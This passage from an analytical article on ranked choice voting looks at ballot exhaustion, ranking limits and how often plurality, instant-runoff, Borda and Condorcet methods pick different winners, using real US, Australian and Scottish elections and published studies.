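A large field can also protect the first-round leader. When there are more candidates than voters are allowed to rank, some voters will use all their rankings on candidates who are eliminated earlier, so their ballots can't help a challenger in the final round.

Suppose voters choose *r* of the *n* candidates at random. If a voter's first choice isn't a finalist, the other *r* − 1 rankings fall among the remaining *n* − 1 candidates, two of whom are finalists. With three rankings, the chance of missing both is

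(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

A similar calculation for five rankings gives the second column of exhaustion rates:

| Candidates | Exhausted with three rankings | Exhausted with five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 58% | 28% |
| 13 | 68% | 42% |
| 30 | 86% | 74% |

Voters do better than random ranking because they tend to rank candidates they expect to do well. New York allowed five rankings in 2021. Of the 468,165 ballots whose first choice was neither Adams nor Garcia, 140,202 (about 30%) were exhausted by the final round. The random calculation gives 42%, even though it assumes that every voter uses all five rankings and many New Yorkers used fewer.

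This exhaustion may still have won Adams the election. Garcia was 104,940 first choices behind and needed 66.0% of the ballots that transferred to either finalist, but she got 64.9%. If about 25% of the ballots had been exhausted instead of 30%, and the additional transfers had split the same way, Garcia would have won.

Nobody knows how those voters would have ranked Adams and Garcia, but exhausted ballots seem to change the winner only rarely. Deshpande and colleagues used several models of voters' preferences to fill in exhausted ballots in 110 contests, including four multi-winner ones in Portland, Oregon. Filling them in seemed likely to change the outcome in only three. Most contests are less close than New York's was, so the same candidate often wins even when many ballots are exhausted.

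There is little evidence that voters are more likely to rank only one candidate when more candidates are running. FairVote reports that a median of 68% of voters rank more than one candidate, rising to 74% in contests with five or more candidates. McCune and colleagues report that a median of 34% of ballots rank only one candidate in four-candidate contests, almost the same as in three-candidate ones. However, these figures do not measure whether voters ranked a finalist. A voter who ranks three candidates will include both finalists in a field of three but may miss both in a field of 13.

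FairVote's figures also suggest that ranking limits cause a minority of exhausted ballots. In American contests that went past the first round, an average of 7.7% of ballots became inactive because voters chose to stop ranking, and 2.1% because of a ranking limit. New York's total was much higher, at 14.9% of all ballots. The national averages understate the effect a limit can have in a large field, because they include many small fields where three or five rankings can cover every serious candidate.

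#### Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea is an extreme case, where dozens of candidates often compete for one parliamentary seat and the leader can have a very low share of first choices. Each voter ranks three candidates, a rule the country has used in general elections since 2007.

A leader with a low share of first choices is easier to overtake, though the limit of three rankings makes it somewhat harder. Suppose that, among 30 candidates, the leader has 16% of first choices, the nearest rival has 12%, and the other 28 share the remaining 72%. If every ballot from those 28 transferred to one of the top two, the rival could win with less than 53% of the transfers. If voters chose their three candidates at random, about 86% of those ballots would rank neither of the top two and be exhausted, and the rival would need about 70% of the rest.

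With so few transfers, the winner could also finish with only a small share of the ballots. If the ballots that do transfer in this example split evenly between the finalists, the leader would win with about 21% of all ballots cast. Voters who use one of their three rankings on a likely finalist would raise that share and make it easier for the rival to catch up. In a field this large, whether plurality and IRV agree depends heavily on whether voters can predict the finalists.

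## How much of the ranking the count needs

Plurality is IRV with a ballot length of one. If voters may rank only one candidate, no ballots transfer when officials eliminate candidates, so the first-round leader wins. Allowing a second ranking, then a third, gradually turns plurality into full IRV. Researchers who have the complete ballots can cut every ranking to one choice, then two, then three, and see when the winner changes.

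### A different winner at each length

Suppose 24 voters choose among four candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | – | – |
| 3 | A | D | C |
| 6 | B | – | – |
| 6 | C | – | – |
| 3 | D | B | – |
| 2 | D | C | – |

If officials count only one ranking per ballot, A wins with seven votes. If they count two, D goes out first, and D's transfers leave B with nine votes, C with eight and A with seven. A goes out next. Three of A's voters ranked D second, but D has already gone, so their ballots are exhausted and B beats C by 9 to 8. If officials count three rankings, those three ballots go to C, who beats B by 11 to 9.

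The example follows a general construction by Tomlinson and colleagues, who prove that up to *k* − 1 of *k* candidates can win as the ballot length changes. A last-place ranking never matters, because officials would reach it only after eliminating everyone else. That leaves only *k* − 1 lengths that can give different results, so the *k* candidates cannot all win. Producing the maximum number of winners takes at least nine voters with three candidates, and at least 2*k*² − 2*k* with more than three. For four candidates that is 24, so the example uses as few voters as possible.

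As the number of rankings counted on each ballot changes, the winners can come in almost any order. One candidate could win whenever that number is odd and another whenever it is even. The main restriction is that a candidate among the first two eliminated under full rankings cannot win when two rankings are counted, a candidate among the first three cannot win when three are counted, and so on.

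To get the maximum number of winners, the plurality winner must be the second candidate eliminated at every longer length, as A is in the example. The ballots of the first candidate eliminated must therefore put every other remaining candidate ahead of the plurality winner. With five or more candidates, at least three would have to overtake the plurality winner. This is impossible if voters and candidates sit on a line from left to right, because those ballots can then go only to the nearest candidate on each side.

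### Cutting real ballots short

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested 168 real elections from PrefLib, a public library of ranked ballots. They cut the rankings to every shorter length and recounted the ballots each time. The winner depended on the length in 42 elections (25%). Two different candidates won at different lengths in 41 of these, and three did in the other.

The share was 14% (12 of 85) where the original ballots allowed five rankings or fewer, and 35% (29 of 83) where they allowed more. The 12 and 29 add up to 41 elections, one short of the total. Longer ballots give more lengths to test, and every contest in the second group had at least six candidates, so the higher rate doesn't show that allowing more rankings makes a result less stable.

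The 25% includes elections where plurality and IRV pick the same winner but some ballot length in between gives another, so it is also not the rate at which the two disagree. In a recount of a 2012 council election in North Ayrshire, Scotland, which had 11 candidates, John Ferguson wins with any number of rankings from one to ten except nine, when Joe Cullinane wins. The study doesn't give a separate rate for plurality against the longest ballots, but that rate cannot be higher than 25%.

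In the larger collection assembled by Dickerson and colleagues, the winner depends on ballot length in 307 of 1,171 contests, or 26.2%. Plurality and full IRV disagree in about 280, or 23.9%, so the winner changes only at an intermediate length in about 27. If plurality and IRV disagreed in the same share of the length-dependent PrefLib elections, they would disagree in about 38 of the 168 PrefLib elections, or 23%.

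That would still be a poor estimate for ordinary public elections. More than half of the 168 contests (87) took place inside anonymous organisations, and one of these had only nine ballots. Another 24 came from Glasgow and Dublin, where voters were electing several members at once. Only 36 were American public elections. Some contests also had a first-round majority, so ballot length could not affect them, and including them lowers the rate.

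The contests that Dickerson and colleagues use, in which voters could rank every candidate, show how quickly extra rankings stop mattering:

| Rankings counted | Contests where the limit could matter | Same winner as with full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 418 | 100% |

Counting second choices removes more than half of the disagreement, and counting third choices removes most of the rest. A limit of three rankings, as in Minneapolis, or five, as in New York, would therefore rarely change the winner if voters still ranked their top candidates in the same order. But a voter with only three rankings may leave out a favourite who has no chance of winning.

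In the 132 contests that were not recounts of multi-seat elections, lower rankings mattered even less. Only three had a different winner with two or more rankings than with full rankings:

| Contest, 2021 | Winner with short rankings | Winner with longer rankings |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Council District 50, Republican primary | Kepi, with one or two | Carr, with three or more |
| Partick East/Kelvindale by-election, Glasgow | Bostani, with one or two | Brown, with three or more |
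| Isle of Bute by-election, Scotland | Findlay, with one to three | McCabe, with four |

In the other 129, counting first and second choices was enough to find the IRV winner.

The number of rankings allowed can matter more in a close race. In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, Kurt Wright led on first choices, but Bob Kiss won under IRV. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated similar electorates by drawing ballots at random from the real ones, and found that either candidate could easily have won if ballots were limited to two rankings.

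Dickerson and colleagues used the same method on the close four-candidate council race in Berkeley in 2014, drawing 1,000 samples of 1,001 ballots each. The winner depended on the length of the rankings in 386 samples. Three of these had three different winners, the most possible with four candidates. On the real ballots, Lori Droste wins at every length.

### When first choices settle the result

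The leader is certain to win if their lead over the second candidate is larger than the number of votes that could still transfer. If officials know only the first-choice totals, this is the same as having a first-round majority. Let the leader have *a* votes, the second candidate *b* and everyone else *r* between them. The leader is safe if

*a* − *b* > *r*, or *a* > *b* + *r*

which means that the leader has more votes than all the other candidates together. Without a majority, the second candidate could always win if enough of the other voters ranked them next.

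Also knowing how many ballots rank each rival above the leader can settle some of these contests. A rival can receive only those ballots, and the leader's total never falls during the count. If the leader has more first choices than any rival has such ballots, the leader wins whatever the order of elimination.

Suppose three candidates have 48%, 42% and 10% of first choices, and half of the third candidate's voters rank nobody else. After the third candidate is eliminated, the second can reach at most 47%. The leader wins without a first-round majority, whoever the other half of those voters ranked next.

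New York election officials use a similar argument to save rounds. They can eliminate several trailing candidates together if their combined votes are fewer than those of the next candidate up. Even if one of them received all the others' votes, that candidate would still be last. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Council District 1, officials eliminated Denny Salas, with 292 votes, and Susan Damplo, with 344, in the same round because the next candidate had 757. This shortens the count without affecting the winner, so identical sets of ballots can take different numbers of rounds in different cities.

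The District 1 primary also shows how long it can take to confirm an obvious result. Christopher Marte led with 8,598 first choices (39.4%), and Jenny Low was second with 3,855. Marte reached a majority only in the sixth round, when he had 9,801 votes, 83 more than Low and Gigi Li combined. But Low was never likely to catch up. Even if no ballots had been exhausted, she would have needed 75% of the ballots that ranked other candidates first. By the end, 3,995 of those ballots had been exhausted, and she got 59% of the rest when she needed 94%.

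### When the result is only predictable

In *Simpler Than You Think*, Deshpande and colleagues look for the smallest number of extra ballots that would have made each losing candidate win in 54 of New York's 2021 Democratic primaries, 52 of Alaska's 2024 elections and Portland's four multi-seat contests.

Checking every possible order of elimination would take too long in a large field, so the method first removes candidates who cannot affect the result. It starts with an allowance of extra ballots, such as 10% of the number cast. It then looks for a group of trailing candidates who would all be eliminated before any of the stronger ones, even if one trailing candidate received the whole allowance and every available transfer from the rest of the group. It removes the group, moves each of their ballots to the voter's next remaining choice, and repeats. Once ten or fewer candidates are left,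 a computer can check the possible orders.

In District 1, for example, Low would have needed about 17% more ballots, all ranking her first. In all 106 single-winner contests, adding only ballots that ranked the losing candidate first was also the way to elect that candidate with the fewest extra ballots, at least within the study's limit of 20% more ballots, or somewhat fewer in the largest fields. More complicated strategies reduced the number needed only when the additions were larger. The fourth-placed candidate in New York's District 23 would have needed 27.0% more ballots if they all ranked that candidate first, but only 20.3% if about a tenth of them ranked a rival first instead. The rival would then have outlasted the actual winner, whose ballots would have helped the fourth-placed candidate.

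Most contests are therefore much simpler than the number of possible rankings suggests. By the formula in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (Rosenman and Liang, 2026), a voter in New York's 2021 mayoral primary could have ranked up to five of the 13 candidates in 173,485 ways. With three candidates, there are only 15 possible ballots.

But even with three candidates left, the winner can be hard to predict, because it can depend on who is eliminated next. Rosenman and Liang describe a Data for Progress poll from the last days of that primary. In its final three, Eric Adams led with 38%, and Kathryn Garcia and Maya Wiley had 31% each. If Garcia was eliminated next, Adams beat Wiley by 54% to 46%. If Wiley was eliminated, Garcia beat Adams by 52% to 48%.

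The same was true of Alaska's special election in August 2022. Mary Peltola would have lost to Nick Begich head-to-head, so her victory depended on Sarah Palin finishing ahead of him, which Peltola's own lead did not affect.

### Filling in exhausted ballots

An exhausted ballot doesn't show which finalist the voter preferred, so a close winner might have lost if everyone had ranked more candidates. If the final margin is *g* votes and there are *e* exhausted ballots, the loser would need this share of them to win:

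½ + *g* / (2*e*)

The transfer formula also gives the share of exhausted ballots the runner-up would have needed to win, with the final margin in place of the original lead. In District 1, Low lost by 3,731 votes and would have needed about 97% of the 3,995 exhausted ballots. In the mayoral primary, Garcia lost by 7,197 votes and would have needed only 52.6% of the 140,202 exhausted ballots.

If every exhausted ballot had gone to the runner-up, the runner-up could have won 27 of the 54 New York contests but only four of the 52 in Alaska. Deshpande and colleagues used six probability models to estimate how likely such changes were. One model assumes that voters with exhausted ballots would have split between the finalists in the same proportions as all the voters who expressed a preference. Another bases the split only on voters with the same first choice. For example, if most of Andrew Yang's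 voters who ranked a finalist preferred Garcia, it assumes that his other voters probably did too.

The three contests in which a different winner was likely were all extremely close:

| Contest | Extra ballots the runner-up needed |
|---|---|
| New York mayor, Democratic primary, 2021 | 0.8% |
| Queens borough president, Democratic primary, 2021 | 0.5% |
| Alaska House District 28, 2024 | 0.1% |

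The models give different results for the mayoral primary. Garcia has almost no chance in the one based on all voters, because slightly more voters preferred Adams overall. But those voters include everyone who ranked Adams or Garcia first, none of whose ballots were exhausted. The model that matches voters by first choice avoids this problem, and under it Garcia would probably have won. It is the better guide here, though voters who stopped ranking may have had different preferences from those who continued.

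When Deshpande and colleagues filled in only the ballots with unused rankings, Garcia was still likely to win, so New York's limit of five rankings doesn't explain the result. Adams had led on first choices, so a Garcia win would have meant that plurality and IRV picked different winners. Incomplete rankings may be the reason both rules picked Adams.

The gap between possible and probable changes in the winners is even wider in multi-seat elections. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) examines 1,070 of them. In an extreme test, filling in the incomplete ballots changed the winners in 745 (69.6%), though by only one seat each time. But for Portland's four contests, Deshpande and colleagues used models to estimate that no losing candidate had more than about an 18% chance of winning a seat.

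### How many voters' lower choices are read

Officials never need the lower choices of a voter whose first choice reaches the final round. In New York's mayoral primary, 473,866 of the 942,031 ballots ranked one of the finalists, Adams or Garcia, first. Officials had to check lower choices on the other 49.7%. About 35% of all ballots moved to one of the finalists, and about 15% were exhausted.

The share of ballots on which officials read past the first choice depends partly on when they stop counting. In District 1 they continued until two candidates were left, and the share was 43%. If they had stopped as soon as Marte had a majority, it would have been 27%.

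The 17% figure from FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, is a slightly different measure. It is the average increase in the finalists' combined vote from the first round to the last, across more than 400 American contests held between 2004 and January 2024.

The 17% is therefore not a share of all voters. In New York's mayoral primary, the finalists' combined vote rose 69%, from 473,866 to 801,829, but the 327,963 additional votes came from only 35% of the ballots.

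The increase varies widely between contests. In Santa Fe's five-candidate mayoral election in 2018, it was 51%, or about 6,700 votes. In Maine's 2nd Congressional District in 2022, Jared Golden and Bruce Poliquin already had 93% of first choices between them. Although 78% of Tiffany Bond's voters ranked a second candidate, only about 5% of all ballots moved to a finalist.

FairVote also compares the 17% with the 6% of ballots that become exhausted, and concludes that IRV brings in about three times as many votes as it loses. This overstates the difference, because the 17% is a share of the finalists' first-round votes, while the 6% is a share of all ballots. In New York's mayoral primary, the same comparison would be 69% against 15%, or nearly five to one, but as shares of all ballots it is 35% against 15%, or a little over two to one.

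A ballot can count in the final round without changing the winner because transfers to one finalist cancel transfers to the other. In the mayoral primary, 212,853 ballots transferred to Garcia and 115,110 to Adams. Garcia gained a net 97,743 votes, but Adams had started 104,940 ahead. The transfers still gave voters influence over the result, since Garcia would have won if about 3,600 of the ballots that transferred to Adams had gone to her instead.

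In District 1, the transfers never came close to changing the winner. The finalists' combined vote rose by 43%, well above FairVote's average, but Marte's lead over Low fell only from 4,743 votes to 3,731.

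## What other counting rules find in the same ballots

An IRV count uses only some of the rankings on the ballots. Even when plurality and IRV pick the same winner, the unused rankings can show that most voters preferred another candidate to that winner. Other counting rules do use those rankings, and researchers have run several of these rules on real ballots.

### Alaska and Burlington

The best-known example is Alaska's special election of August 2022, in which plurality and IRV both favoured Mary Peltola although Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. The ballot data in Graham-Squire and McCune, which leave out write-in candidates, show what else voters wrote:

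| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody else ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 |
| Palin | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 |

Officials eliminated Begich first, so they counted only the second choices in the top row. Another 81,485 voters, 43% of the total, had ranked Begich second behind one of the finalists, but those second choices had no effect.

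To compare Begich with Peltola alone, add the second choices of Sarah Palin's voters to each candidate's first choices. Begich wins by 87,888 to 79,446. The same calculation for Begich and Palin, using Peltola's voters, gives Begich 101,217 to 63,621. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but that total mistakenly includes Palin's first choices instead of Begich's.)

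Begich lost because he had 5,164 fewer first choices than Palin. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home, officials would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have beaten Peltola, giving those voters their second choice instead of their third.

In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, IRV changed the winner but still did not elect the Condorcet winner. These were the ballots when three candidates for mayor were left:

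| Highest-ranked of the three | Kiss next | Montroll next | Wright next | Neither of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 |

Kurt Wright, a Republican, led with 3,297 votes, ahead of Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, with 2,982 and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, with 2,554. After Montroll was eliminated, Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll would have beaten both head-to-head, Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

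Plurality would therefore have elected Wright, who would have lost head-to-head to either of the other two. IRV elected Kiss, who would have beaten Wright but lost to Montroll. Montroll would have won only under a rule designed to elect the Condorcet winner. Plurality can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head, but IRV cannot, because its winner always beats the other finalist.

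With three candidates, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices, as McCune and Wilson point out. Any other Condorcet winner reaches the final pair and wins there. The main argument for accepting IRV's result in such cases is that the Condorcet winner had so few first choices, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate a winner with the fewest. Whether Begich should have won depends on how much weight first choices deserve. He was the first choice of only 28.5% of voters, but 72% ranked him first or second, compared with 50% for Peltola.

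### Giving points for every ranking

The Borda count uses every ranking and eliminates no candidates. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third elects the same candidate as the two-one-zero scale used earlier, as long as every voter ranks all the candidates.

The Borda count is harder to apply when voters leave some candidates unranked. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tested five versions of the count on 421 American elections. In the averaged version, the unranked candidates share the leftover points equally, so a ballot that ranks only one of three candidates gives that candidate three points and the others 1.5 each. In the modified version, the same ballot gives the ranked candidate one point and the others none.

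All five versions elect Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington. In Alaska, the averaged version gives Begich 400,369.5 points, Peltola 375,646 and Palin 355,962.5.

The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner whom both plurality and IRV elect. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Donovan Richards led Elizabeth Crowley by 80,491 first choices to 80,299 and beat her by 92,222 to 91,153 in the final round. Richards would also have beaten the third candidate, Jimmy Van Bramer, head-to-head. All five versions of the Borda count elect Crowley, because 44,400 voters ranked her second and only 41,448 ranked Richards second.

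A candidate with a majority of first choices can lose under the Borda count, which is impossible under plurality or IRV. In Alaska's House District 6 in 2022, Sarah Vance, a Republican, had 4,960 of the 9,519 first choices, or 52%. The averaged version of the Borda count would elect Louis Flora, an independent, by 92.5 points. About half of Flora's voters ranked the other independent second, which left Vance last with one point from each of them. Nearly four fifths of Vance's voters ranked nobody else, and each of those ballots gave Flora 1.5 points.

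In the 228 contests with a first-round majority, the majority's favourite lost only once under the averaged version, in District 6, and three times under the modified version.

A more general problem is that ranking a second candidate can hurt the first under the Borda count but not under IRV, the rule all these voters were using when they filled in their ballots. Fox and Bruyns found that in 22% of the elections, a losing candidate could have won under the averaged version if enough of their supporters had ranked fewer candidates. In a version that gives full points to the ranked candidates and none to the rest, the figure was 47%. Voters who understood this would probably rank fewer candidates, so recounting IRV ballots may not show who would win a real Borda election.

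### How often the rules agree

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, ran several rules on 452 political contests for a single seat, most of them American, and on 69 elections in trade unions and similar organisations:

| Same winner | Political contests | Unions and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and IRV | 93.1% | 79.7% |
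| Plurality and Borda | 91.4% | 76.8% |
| IRV and Borda | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Plurality and the Condorcet winner | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| IRV and the Condorcet winner | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Borda and the Condorcet winner | 95.6% | 89.4% |

The political contests include some with a first-round majority, so the 6.9% disagreement rate is comparable to a figure from FairVote, which campaigns for IRV. FairVote reports that the first-round leader lost in 6% of American contests with three or more candidates.

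Converted from percentages to counts, the results show that plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 33 of the 450 political contests that had one, and IRV failed in seven. The two rules picked different winners in 31 of the 452 contests. These totals imply that IRV alone elected the Condorcet winner in 26 to 28 contests, and plurality alone in no more than two. When the rules disagreed, IRV usually elected the candidate who would have beaten every other candidate head-to-head.

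Plurality and IRV picked the same winner in 421 contests. Another candidate would have beaten every opponent head-to-head in only two to five of those, as Begich would have in Alaska. When the two rules agreed in this collection, their shared winner was therefore the Condorcet winner about 99% of the time.

McCune and McCune compared seven rules on more than 200 American elections and concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theory suggests. Fox and Bruyns report that, of all the pairs of rules in that study, plurality and a version of the Borda count picked the same winner least often, about 76% of the time. Calia and colleagues found a much higher rate for plurality and Borda, 91.4%.

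The two studies handle short ballots differently, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from the elections they include. At least 147 of McCune and McCune's contests had no first-round majority, while Calia and colleagues include many one-sided races, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders withdrew.

Short ballots also raise agreement among the counting rules. Calia and colleagues found that in 430 of the single-seat elections, an average of 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate.

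#### America, Australia and Scotland

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* covers a larger set of about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political. It compares IRV with Condorcet methods, which elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head, if there is one. They picked the same winner in the overwhelming majority of real elections, and the paper concludes that choosing between them would make little practical difference.

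Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* covers 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish contests, and presents the results by country. Most of the Australian contests were local elections in New South Wales, so they are weak evidence about federal seats, where voters must rank every candidate. Most of the Scottish contests were multi-seat council elections, and only 13 had a first-round majority, so the researchers also recounted the Scottish ballots with only one candidate from each party.

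IRV sometimes misses the candidate with the broadest support, but McCune and Wilson found, using nearly the same collection, that it almost never elects a weak candidate. They ran each IRV count until three candidates were left and then calculated averaged Borda scores. The IRV winner had the lowest score in none of the 401 American contests, none of the 325 Australian ones, and four of the 1,128 Scottish ones. With one candidate per party, the Scottish figure fell to two.

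Volić (2025), a co-author of the study, makes a much stronger claim about it in *Ranked choice voting outperforms the winner-take-all system*, which the campaign group Rank the Vote republished. He reports that ranked choice voting picked strong candidates, meaning those with many first choices and broad support among other voters, up to 18 times more often than plurality did.

That ratio cannot apply to the Condorcet winners in Calia and colleagues' 450 political contests. Plurality elected 92.7% of them, so no rule could have elected more than 1.08 times as many. The ratio of failures is much larger. Plurality missed the Condorcet winner nearly five times as often as IRV did, which means IRV elected 26 more of them.

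### How often each rule misses the Condorcet winner

IRV also almost always elects the Condorcet winner in contests where no candidate has a majority of first choices. Of the 182 such contests that Graham-Squire and McCune examined, 181 had a Condorcet winner. IRV failed to elect that candidate only in Burlington and Alaska, or 1.1% of the time.

We can estimate how often plurality would have failed to elect the Condorcet winner in the same contests from how often the first-round leader lost. In the 179 contests other than Burlington and Alaska, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, so plurality would have failed to do so whenever the leader lost. In FairVote's tally, leaders lost about 9% of the contests that went past the first round. If that rate held for all the contests here, about 16 leaders lost, including Wright in Burlington. Plurality would also have failed in Alaska, where the leader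 won but was not the Condorcet winner, which brings the total to about 17, or 9.4%.

By this estimate, plurality missed the Condorcet winner between eight and nine times as often as IRV, but just one more IRV miss would reduce that ratio to less than six. Calia and colleagues found a ratio of nearly five in a broader collection that includes some Irish and British ballots.

Borda's miss rate falls between the two. Fox and Bruyns found that the five versions of Borda they tested missed the Condorcet winner in 2.6% to 5.5% of the 419 American elections that had one. They compare this with 1.1% for IRV, but many of their elections had a first-round majority, in which case IRV always elects the Condorcet winner. If IRV missed two of the 419, its rate would be only 0.5%.

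According to McCune and Wilson, IRV also failed to elect the Condorcet winner in the 2021 race for mayor of Hunters Hill, Australia, and in a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah, which filled more than one seat.

Losing candidates also affect who wins less often under IRV than under plurality. Calia and colleagues defined a spoiler as a losing candidate whose removal from the ballots would change the winner. In 444 elections, they found 29 spoilers under plurality, eight under the Borda count and five under IRV. By this definition, Palin was a spoiler in Alaska under IRV.

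#### When nobody beats everyone

More than 99% of the elections in McCune and Wilson's collection have a Condorcet winner. In the rest, the rankings cannot show which rule chose correctly, because for any winner there is another candidate whom most voters with a preference between the two ranked higher.

The 2022 election for an Oakland school board seat is the clearest example, since voters could rank all three candidates. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives the ballot counts. Nick Resnick led with 10,015 first choices, followed by Mike Hutchinson with 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo with 8,190. The head-to-head results form a circle:

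| Winner | Loser | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 |
| Resnick | Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 |
| Manigo | Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 |

Plurality elects Resnick and IRV elects Hutchinson. Fox and Bruyns found that four Borda versions elect Resnick and the modified version elects Hutchinson.

The election was so close that a software setting initially produced the wrong winner. The county's count left out 235 ballots whose first ranking was blank or named a write-in candidate. As a result, Hutchinson was in last place instead of Manigo, and Resnick won the final round. After officials found the mistake, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

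Robin Worlobah won a 2021 Minneapolis council race by 19 votes under IRV and would also have won under plurality, but there was no Condorcet winner. Worlobah led the first round by fewer than 50 votes, according to Fox and Bruyns. Voters preferred Cam Gordon to Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and all five Borda versions elect Yusra Arab. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so complete rankings might have produced a Condorcet winner.

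### Why elections in private organisations differ

Older studies of voting rules often relied on ballots from unions and professional associations, because few governments published complete rankings. Calia and colleagues' dataset includes 69 elections from unions and similar organisations. Plurality and IRV picked different winners in about 20% of them, almost three times the rate in political contests. Nicolaus Tideman, an economist who studies voting, collected these ballots, and the organisations are anonymous.

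Calia and colleagues suspect that the political contests had more clear favourites. They found that rules disagree mostly when the leading candidates have similar Borda scores.

The size of the electorate may also matter, because a few unusual ballots can change the order of the candidates when there are few voters. The union elections had fewer voters than many political ones. In the Mallows simulations, plurality and a runoff agreed more often with 300 voters than with 100. Many private elections have no parties to settle on one candidate beforehand, so similar candidates may be more likely to split the vote.

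IRV nevertheless elected the Condorcet winner in 65 of the 66 union and similar elections that had one, nearly the same rate as in political contests. Plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 54. The closer contests seem to have hurt plurality much more than IRV, though with so few elections, IRV's true rate could be several points lower.

The presidential elections of the American Psychological Association (APA) are private but much larger. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* describes a study of four of these elections by psychologist and political scientist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. Graham-Squire and McCune report that researchers have also used APA ballots to generate tens of thousands of simulated elections, and that IRV very rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

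Even with thousands of voters, an APA election can be close enough for the counting rule to change the winner. In 2007, James Bray led on first choices by 4,126 to 3,929, won under IRV and was the Condorcet winner. But the runner-up had more Borda points, 39,518 to Bray's 39,424. The runner-up also had more second choices and appeared on about 200 more ballots.

Counting rules can also agree more often in a very small electorate than in a public election. The Baseball Writers' Association of America chooses award winners by a modified Borda count, and in 72 of the 77 sets of ballots that Calia and colleagues examined, every rule picked the same winner. They think this is mainly because the association publishes each writer's name, which pressures voters to support a consensus choice.

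One exception was the American League's 2016 Cy Young Award for pitching. Justin Verlander had 14 of the 30 first-place votes and Rick Porcello had eight, so Verlander would have won under plurality. But all 16 writers who did not put Verlander first ranked Porcello above him, and Porcello won the award. IRV would also have elected Porcello, who was the Condorcet winner.

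## Would voters and candidates have acted the same under plurality?

Recounts of ranked ballots treat first choices as plurality votes. The main objection to this method is that many people would have voted differently if they could name only one candidate. Some would have abandoned a favourite who had little chance of winning, and some candidates would not have run. A recount compares two ways of counting the same rankings, so it misses any changes in how people vote or who runs that a switch of rules could cause.

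### When voters move before the count

Suppose A has 42% of first choices, B has 38% and C has 20%, and three quarters of C's supporters prefer B to A. IRV elects B by 53% to 47%, while a plurality count of the same ballots elects A. In a real plurality election, C's supporters would probably know from the polls that C was running third. If half of them voted for whichever of A and B they preferred, B would win by 45.5% to 44.5%. Recounting the IRV ballots under plurality rules would therefore show a disagreement between the two systems, even though B would have won under both.

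The transfer formula gives the share of voters who would have to desert the third candidate in this way. Let *L* be the leader's lead with three candidates left, and *M* the challenger's margin of victory after the transfers. The transfers are worth a net *L* + *M* votes to the challenger. If a share *d* of the same voters desert under plurality, and split as the transfers did, the challenger wins when

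*d* > *L* / (*L* + *M*)

Only voters who ranked one of the finalists count here, because the others expressed no preference between them. Six come-from-behind wins give very different answers:

| Contest | Leader's lead | Challenger's final margin | Desertion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish president, 1990 | 82,219 | 86,557 | 49% |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | 2,467 | 2,191 | 53% |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 315 | 250 | 56% |
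| Denison, Australian House, 2010 | 7,640 | about 1,580 | 83% |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 26,482 | 4,054 | 87% |
| Richmond, Australian House, 1990 | 9,540 | 684 | 93% |

The San Francisco figures come from the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune reproduce. Where more than three candidates ran, the table is based on the assumption that supporters of the weaker ones had already shifted their votes as they did in the IRV count.

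Even the lower figures hold only if voters know which candidate to abandon. In San Francisco, only 797 votes separated the second and third candidates at this stage. In Denison, Andrew Wilkie won after placing third on first choices, so supporters of the second-placed Liberal candidate would have had to switch to him. Under plurality, voters trying to unite against Labor could easily have picked the wrong challenger.

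Desertion can also make IRV and plurality pick different winners even when a recount of first choices shows the same one. Suppose an independent has 36% of first choices and two party candidates have 34% and 30%. The independent wins after transfers and would also win a plurality recount of those ballots. In an actual plurality election, however, some supporters might doubt that an independent could win. If one in ten of the independent's supporters voted for the stronger party candidate instead, that candidate would win by 37.6% to 32.4%. The independent might also have stayed out of the race, in which case a party candidate would have won.

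### Experiments that change the rule

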